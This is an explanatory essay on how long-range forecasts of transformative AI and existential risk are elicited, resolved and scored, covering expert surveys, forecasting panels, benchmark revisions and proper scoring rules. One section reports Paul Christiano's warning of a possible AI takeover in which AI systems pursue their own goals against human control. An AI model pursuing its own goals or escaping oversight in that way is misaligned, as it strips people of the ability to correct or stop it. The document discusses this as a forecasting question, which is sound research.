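# Scoring long-range forecasts of transformative AI, and the psychological effects of reasoning about existential risk

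## What is being forecast, and why its accuracy and its effects are in dispute

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are one of two kinds. The first, called a timeline, gives a date, or a range of dates with probabilities, for when AI will reach some level of ability. The second gives the probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently harm humanity in some other way. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and amateurs all publish such forecasts, which shape expectations in government and industry. People disagree about whether anyone can check the forecasts, since the outcomes may be decades away, and about whether thinking hard about human extinction is bad for those who do it.

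### The terms

Timelines are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most valuable mental work at least as well as people do. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in all. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked it.

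They also separate three events that a single date can conflate: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then it enters widely used products; then it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these events can be long. American factories began using electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Adoption can also be fast, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

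Existential risk is the broad term for human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

### Giving a probability to something that can happen only once

A 10% chance of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten has a plain meaning because anyone can repeat the draw and count the results. A one-off event such as the arrival of AGI can't be repeated, so people usually read its probability as a degree of belief. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some year thinks it about as likely as drawing the red ball, and would regard odds of nine to one against as a fair bet. Whether or not AGI arrives by then, the outcome can't prove that single forecast wrong, as it could a forecast of 0% or 100%.

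Probability estimates can be checked when the same person has made many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty unrelated events. If about ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If twenty-five happen, the estimates were too low.

Good forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. A volcano that has erupted in ten of the past two hundred years has a base rate of 5% a year, and a geologist can adjust that figure using current evidence. The arrival of machines more capable than people has no earlier cases to count, and much of the argument is over which other events to use for comparison.

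### Who produces the numbers

Forecasts of transformative AI come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms and models. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers in a large 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, though changing the wording of the question can shift such answers by decades. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone who wants to enter one. The pooled date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on a definition that sets a lower bar than many others. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled when there would be enough computing power to match the human brain, and her median was about 2050. Later analysts who put newer trends into similar models got dates around 2030.

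FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecast dates that well-known individuals published over three years. The company sells forecasting, and it admits to stretching some people's definitions to fit. Most of those on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

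Sarma and colleagues treat the shared shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods. It is doubtful that the methods are independent, because survey respondents, users of forecasting platforms and modellers follow the same news and often one another.

The last group, superforecasters, earned that name by forecasting other subjects. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. Their records are based largely on questions with short deadlines.

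### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and superforecasters the same questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts of the kind a policymaker might consult: computer scientists who work on AI, economists, staff of AI companies, and people in AI policy. A sample of the American public also answers the questions. LEAP issues a new survey every month and will run for at least three years.

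LEAP differs from an opinion poll in several ways. Each question comes with written criteria for deciding later what happened. Pay depends partly on accuracy, under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they truly believe. Panelists also write out their reasons, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Some deadlines are months away and others decades away, so that the institute can learn whether people who do well on the early questions hold different views about the distant ones. Recruitment is the weak point, because fewer than one in ten of the people on the institute's lists of candidates took part. Murphy and colleagues report that reweighting the answers to match the make-up of the original lists leaves the main findings unchanged, but reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

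The latest AGI dates come from the eighth survey, of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast whether a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

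Because of that assumption, the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be slightly wrong. An even chance by 2050 under that assumption, combined with an 80% chance of AGI this century, gives a 40% chance overall. The overall probability doesn't reach 60% until 2065, so the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI more likely than not falls between the two. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

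The same survey also asked about transformative AI, though without using the term. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it about 32%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters more than experts.

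For harm, the newest figures date from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median member of the public 35%. The panel also considered a catastrophe on another scale altogether, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert's probabilities depended on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

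| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. Each row applies only if progress takes the course it describes, so neither is an overall forecast. The figures are also not probabilities of extinction, since a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions alive.

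The next survey, in June and July, covered benefits instead of dates and risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans in 2100 to have a life expectancy of 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel thus associates rapid progress with both greater danger and longer lives.

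### A warning with a three-year deadline

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they did not, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination, which makes it an existential risk on the broad definition.

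Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, though he hopes governments will intervene and the true figure will be lower. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview of 16 November, pressed him about the coming year. He answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, shared the stage with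 him and gave a similarly grim account.

Christiano forecast a takeover, while the LEAP panel forecast a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A takeover need not kill that many people, and the panel answered in the spring, before the months that Christiano described as extremely alarming. But these differences do not easily explain the gap between the forecasts. If there is a 50% chance of a takeover by late 2029, and only one takeover in five would kill a tenth of humanity, the chance of such a catastrophe is about 10%. The median expert, assuming rapid progress, put it at 1% by 2030.

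### What people disagree about

Those who think these forecasts can be tested point out that people who forecast the distant future usually forecast the near future too, and that their near-term predictions can be checked sooner. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and finds that its technical predictions held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo could sort them this way only because the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. AI systems can now also help with the checking. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though it remains unclear how far that success carries over to unusual ones.

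Sceptics regard a date for AGI or a probability of extinction as an opinion expressed as a number. They can cite much of what Sarma and colleagues set out. No expert has a track record on AGI itself. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, reach very different conclusions, which suggests that those conclusions depend in good part on something other than the data. Past forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. LEAP's median of 2050 falls within that range, but the Metaculus date and Christiano's do not.

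The disagreement is largely about whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions that won't have answers for decades. Murphy and colleagues treat this as an open question and built LEAP partly to answer it. Sarma and colleagues are more doubtful. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), in which superforecasters and domain experts remained far apart on AI risk after months of structured argument. Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. If governments slow AI down and no takeover has happened by November 2029, an observer will struggle to tell whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent a takeover. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody able to score the forecasts.

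The other dispute is about how the forecasts affect the people who make and hear them. Christiano told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them is an AI accident, and that they should be trying to react immediately. Wells, a political journalist, began his account by admitting that he found it hard to believe he was writing it. Some critics think that dwelling on such claims distorts judgement, because a vivid enough catastrophe comes to seem probable, and then to justify almost anything. Others worry more about distress, meaning anxiety, low mood or trouble getting through the day. These concerns are separate, because people can be well or badly calibrated about AI whether or not it distresses them.

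The reply is that alarm is the sane response to a real danger and calm would be a mistake. This defence depends on the dispute over accuracy, because how much alarm is reasonable depends on whether the risk is closer to 1% or 50%, and measuring people's anxiety can't establish that. The dispute over effects also bears on accuracy. If thinking about extinction for a long time does distort judgement, the forecasts that most need checking are those of the people who have thought about it longest.

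## How questions are written and probabilities drawn out

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to pick an event, define it clearly enough that people can later tell whether it happened, ask forecasters about it, and record their answers as numbers. A mistake at any of these steps affects the numbers, and a reader who sees only the numbers can't detect it.

### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Two people who bet on "AGI by 2030" could disagree about whether the deadline is the start or the end of that year, whether the system has to be on sale to customers or can exist only inside a company, and what it has to be able to do.

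A first rewrite could borrow from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers and defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition covers help and cost, but the word "every" makes the question hard to resolve, because one obscure task at which people still beat machines would be enough for a "no", and nobody has a list of every task. Later versions of the survey also asked respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone uses them for it. This is sensible, but it means the event could happen without leaving any public trace.

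*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey carried out in 2019, gives a more precise definition. Machines must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks come from O\*NET, a US database of occupations and the work they involve. Without a fixed year, the human standard would rise as workers got better by using AI. Checking whether a system meets the definition would still require testing it on thousands of tasks.

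LEAP's definition, given earlier, also fixes the standard for human performance at how professionals performed in 2025. Although the definition is detailed, the Forecasting Research Institute settles the question by a panel vote rather than by measurement.

To get two strangers to the same answer without a vote, the question has to include the test. Something like this might do:

> By the end of 31 December 2030, will an organisation independent of AI developers have published a test in which one AI system on general sale matched the median worker on at least 450 of 500 tasks? The tasks must be non-physical and drawn at random from the 2025 edition of O\*NET, and the system must attempt them without human help. A result counts as a match if it costs no more than the work of a median worker in that job and professional graders who don't know whose work they are reading rate it as good. If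 nobody has published such a test, the answer is no.

The strangers should now agree, but they are forecasting something other than whether AGI arrives. A "no" could mean that AI fell short, or that nobody paid for the test. Someone who is 90% sure of AGI by 2030 might reasonably give this question a 30% chance of resolving "yes". Most attempts to make a question about AGI easier to settle also move it away from what people wanted to know.

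### What decides the answer

The organisers of the XPT tried several ways around this problem with much the same people, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar reports the results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

One question relied on a trusted judge by having forecasters predict whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. This is easy to settle by finding out what Bostrom thinks, but forecasters have to predict his standards as well as the technology. He might be easily impressed or never satisfied. He was born in 1973, so a deadline of 2100 also needs a rule for who decides if he dies first.

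Another question required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Outside observers can check each item. But a system could pass all four and have little effect on the world, or a far more capable system could fail only because nobody had taught it the game.

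A third approach was to use a published statistic. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world economic output in one year exceeds 115% of the highest output of any earlier year. Statisticians already produce that figure, and the comparison is with the highest earlier year so that a recovery from a slump doesn't count. But AI could take over most office work, or kill a great many people, without the economy ever growing by 15% in a year. The survey also defined AGI more loosely, with no test for it, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally deep transformation.

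| What has to happen | Median superforecaster | Median expert, all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| One system passes the four-part checklist | even odds by 2060 | even odds by 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or an equal transformation, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output exceeds 115% of its previous peak, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

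People who quote "the superforecasters' AGI timeline" could be quoting any of the first three rows. Superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 a higher probability than AGI by 2070, which looks odd unless they expect him to say AGI exists well before machines can replace workers.

The answers about economic growth can't be explained that way. The same survey included the growth question with a deadline of 2100, and the median expert gave 10%, less than the 16% for 2070. Among the AI specialists, the medians were 5% for 2100 and 15% for 2070. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too. Verbal answers didn't match the numbers either. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that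 AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072.

Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent, though they filled in the survey unpaid and without discussion, after a long tournament. The main tournament, which rewarded accuracy and had people write out their reasons, probably drew more careful answers. But most published AI forecasts are made under conditions closer to the survey's.

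### Benchmarks that change while the question is open

Some forecasters avoid defining AGI by asking when AI will reach a certain score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The research group METR, for example, times human experts on software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. This length is called the system's time horizon. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

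A benchmark may stop being useful before a question like this can be settled. When that survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between three hours and three and a half. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when the best systems score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart. The makers then usually write a harder version, and anyone tracking the trend has to decide how to join the old scores to the new ones.

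*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how reliable those joins are. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but audited the records instead. His sample, frozen on 12 August 2026, has 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with weights anyone can download.

Many forecasts assume that more computing power in training brings more ability, so Costa looked for systems with public figures for both training compute and METR's time horizon, and found seven. All 35 downloadable systems had a compute figure, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. These gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a forecaster who treats them as random is making an assumption about company secrecy, probably without noticing.

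Costa then compared the scores of seven systems that had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's benchmark. In his fit, a doubling of the horizon on the old version became about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. It would have remained a doubling if the revision had changed every horizon by the same proportion. Because the difference compounds, two systems 32-fold apart on the old version would be about 65-fold apart on the new one. Someone who splices the two series together could mistake part of this widening for faster progress.

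For another pair of tests, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the result depended on the scale used. The gaps between the six systems that had taken both tests were about 30% wider on MMLU-Pro in raw percentages, but about the same size on both tests when measured on two scales designed for percentages. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems that had taken both tests, but he had only seven for the earlier pair and six for this one.

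The record also relied heavily on one source, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements. Any flaw in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52. By a standard measure of concentration, the record was about as varied as if it had fewer than two equally large sources.

Costa chose the systems himself, so the percentages describe his sample, not the whole field. The shortage of compute data also matters less to someone who plots scores against release dates, and Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful. The revision problem affects both this kind of forecast and the kind based on compute. He proposes that forecasters publish, along with the date, the version of the benchmark, the rule for linking it to other versions, the system's tools and computing budget, and a plan fixed in advance for checking the method against later results. Anyone who bets on a benchmark score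 for 2030 would need at least the benchmark version and the linking rule, plus a rule for what happens if METR stops running the test.

### Asking researchers for a date

After writing a question, researchers must decide whom to ask. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and that group was the most likely to reply. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who attend AGI conferences may well know more about AGI, but they are also likely to think it is coming.

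For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They sent the invitations in October 2023, to around 20,000 people according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends the method. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) answered, and most received $50. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people already worried about extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

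The answers are a bigger problem than the sample. The sample is decent by the standards of such surveys, but with a response rate of 15%, the people who responded may differ from those who didn't in ways that nobody measured.

Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two formats, assigned at random. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set numbers of years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40, according to the AI Impacts wiki. Both groups were giving the same information, three points on a curve of probability against time, but the first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. That gap, from about 2040 to 2057, is slightly larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to wording within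 a single definition.

Respondents were assigned a format at random, so a real difference of opinion between the halves is very unlikely. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and they don't say what causes it. One guess, which the survey can't test, is that people are reluctant to give a high probability to anything within ten years but are willing to name a nearby year when asked for the year with a 10% chance.

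The well-known date of 2047 combines answers from the two formats. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the 1,714 curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, so this isn't the median respondent's date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the same data, using the median instead of the average and pooling the HLMI answers with answers to a question about occupations. This moves the 50% date to 2073. The shape of the fitted curves made little difference.

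### Tasks by 2047, jobs by 2116

That other question was about "full automation of labor", which the survey defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of 774 respondents answered it, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. But the 2023 survey put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

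Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions told respondents to consider only feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment should not have affected their answers. Some respondents may have ignored this instruction, in which case their answers aren't about the event the questions defined.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers to the two questions differ. If the questions describe the same event, they write, the gap is an effect of wording. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they appear. In addition, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after a warm-up that the HLMI question lacked, in which respondents gave dates for the automation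 of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain a 69-year gap, unless researchers privately think a collapse of science is quite likely. The warm-up is a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work and then searched for the hardest job to automate is thinking of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Grace and colleagues could test this by giving the warm-up to a random half of the respondents.

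Although no individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions, the survey shows that a typical AI researcher has no settled date in mind. People work out an answer on the spot, from whatever the question makes them think of. So the survey is weak evidence for 2047 or 2116 in particular. Changes between surveys with identical wording are easier to interpret, because the wording probably introduces a similar bias each time.

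The questions about extinction contain a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions. The median probability was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and it was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% for the same outcome brought about specifically by people's inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace correctly notes in the FAQ that every version gave a median of at least 5%, but these answers can support little more than that.

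### Very small probabilities

The XPT's organisers found a much larger difference than that between 5% and 10% when they surveyed the public. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their answers as "1 in X" after seeing a list of ten events with their odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

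| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

For extinction caused by AI, the second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. The respondents' views can hardly have changed that much. Most people have no precise number in mind for such an event, so they choose one that feels low on the scale they are given. That is 1 or 2 on a percentage scale, but one in many millions after a list of examples that runs down to the chance of a newborn becoming president.

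The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which of them mattered. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader thought that percentages push people towards answers between 1% and 99%. Another suspected the examples, and suggested testing this by showing some people rare events written as percentages and others everyday events written as "1 in X".

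Asking for percentages doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier research, the median US respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, while the most common answer was around 1%. That median is more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, though the samples differed.

AI's share of the total extinction risk, however, was similar in both formats, at two-fifths in percentages and half in the "1 in X" answers. These ratios of medians are rough, but they suggest that people can compare dangers even when they can't put a number on any of them. A YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities cites didn't ask for probabilities, but asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction. In 2023, about 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI or robots. This kind of poll ranks the risks but doesn't show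 how large any of them is.

It is less clear whether specialists are as easily swayed. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format probably mattered less for the tournament's own forecasters, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That's plausible, but even if a different format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their median of 3% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

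Grace takes up the same worry about AI researchers. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers. This is a good answer to the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but a weaker one to the idea that respondents had no number at all until they saw a box for a percentage. Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures, although one would expect reflection to lower an inflated number. But people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it, so the comparison is weak evidence that the figures aren't inflated.

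### Weighting experts and letting them talk

Engineers and ecologists often lack data and have to rely on expert judgement, so they have developed stricter ways to collect it. Two of the best known are Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, and the IDEA protocol, which organises how experts discuss a question.

In the classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give three values for each unknown quantity. They think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second, and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The analyst mixes the real questions with "seed" questions from the same field, usually ten or more. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

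The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, and a well-calibrated expert should find the truth in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures how far the actual shares *s* are from the expected shares *p* with the formula

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions and the sum runs over the four bins. A chi-squared test turns the result into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001.

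The analyst multiplies this calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Without the information score, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The product is the expert's weight in the combined forecast, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration dominates the product, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Halving the width of every range adds only about 0.7 to the information score, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands.

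IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Its developers, many of them at the University of Melbourne, wanted to keep the benefits of discussion without letting the most senior or loudest person decide the answer. Each expert first studies the question and answers in private. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means. They then answer again in private, without having to agree, and the facilitator combines these second answers, often with a simple average. The facilitator can also include seed questions and weight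 the experts as Cooke does.

Forecasters of AI timelines would benefit from discussing what the question means. If one researcher says 2047 and another says 2116, a short conversation might reveal that one was thinking about tasks and the other about whole jobs, such as a surgeon's. Discussion doesn't guarantee agreement, though. The XPT had four stages of individual and team forecasting, and Hadshar reports that for the date on the four-part checklist, the spread of estimates shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI specialists. With only nine specialists, one or two people could account for the growth.

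Weighting experts by their performance, whether in Cooke's model or as an addition to IDEA, requires suitable seed questions. For AI there are plenty with short deadlines, such as next year's benchmark scores, chip sales, the electricity that data centres use, and the share of firms that pay for AI tools. LEAP's early questions could serve as seeds and show which experts give ranges that are too narrow. An analyst could then give less weight to those experts' dates for AGI, provided that people who are overconfident about next year also tend to be overconfident about 2050. For extinction there are no seed questions. The nearest substitutes are questions about rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, which can at least test whether a person can tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

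## How a forecast is scored, and how little one outcome can show

After a question closes, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. A badly chosen rule rewards people for saying things they don't believe. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), forecasters earn a payment equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the maximum payment is a dollar, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect 0.7 × 70 cents plus 0.3 × 30 cents, or 58 cents. If they claim to be certain it will happen, they can expect 70 cents.

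### Two rules that reward honesty

Meteorologists ran into this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" because it was easier to work out what would score well than what the weather would do. His remedy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

(p − y)²

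Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's own version also counted the gap for the event not happening, so its scores are twice as large.)

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The score they should expect is

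q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster states, and the term before it is zero only if p equals q. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they state what they believe, which makes the scoring rule proper.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Someone who believes q but states p expects to do worse than an honest forecaster by

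q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. So the log score is proper too.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. They add that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

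Both proofs assume that people want the best average score, which isn't always true. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that is proper for other people may not be proper for those who dislike risk, because they may adjust their answers to avoid a very bad result. If the organiser doesn't know how forecasters feel about risk, fixed payments can generally reveal only whether they think an event is more likely than not. Such payments wouldn't distinguish someone who gives extinction a 40% chance from someone who gives it a 0.1% chance.

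Prizes for first place also reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Weak forecasters gain by exaggerating, because a lucky long shot is their best hope of winning. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best forecaster can gain by moving forecasts towards 50%. In its example, one contestant knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. With 32 or more questions, the informed contestant is more likely to win by saying 30% and 70% than by staying close to 10% and 90%, because moderate forecasts protect a lead. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem in this example, although many organisers assume it does.

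### Ten forecasts taken apart

Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions about AI in 2027, giving 80% to five of the events and 20% to the other five.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Brier scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

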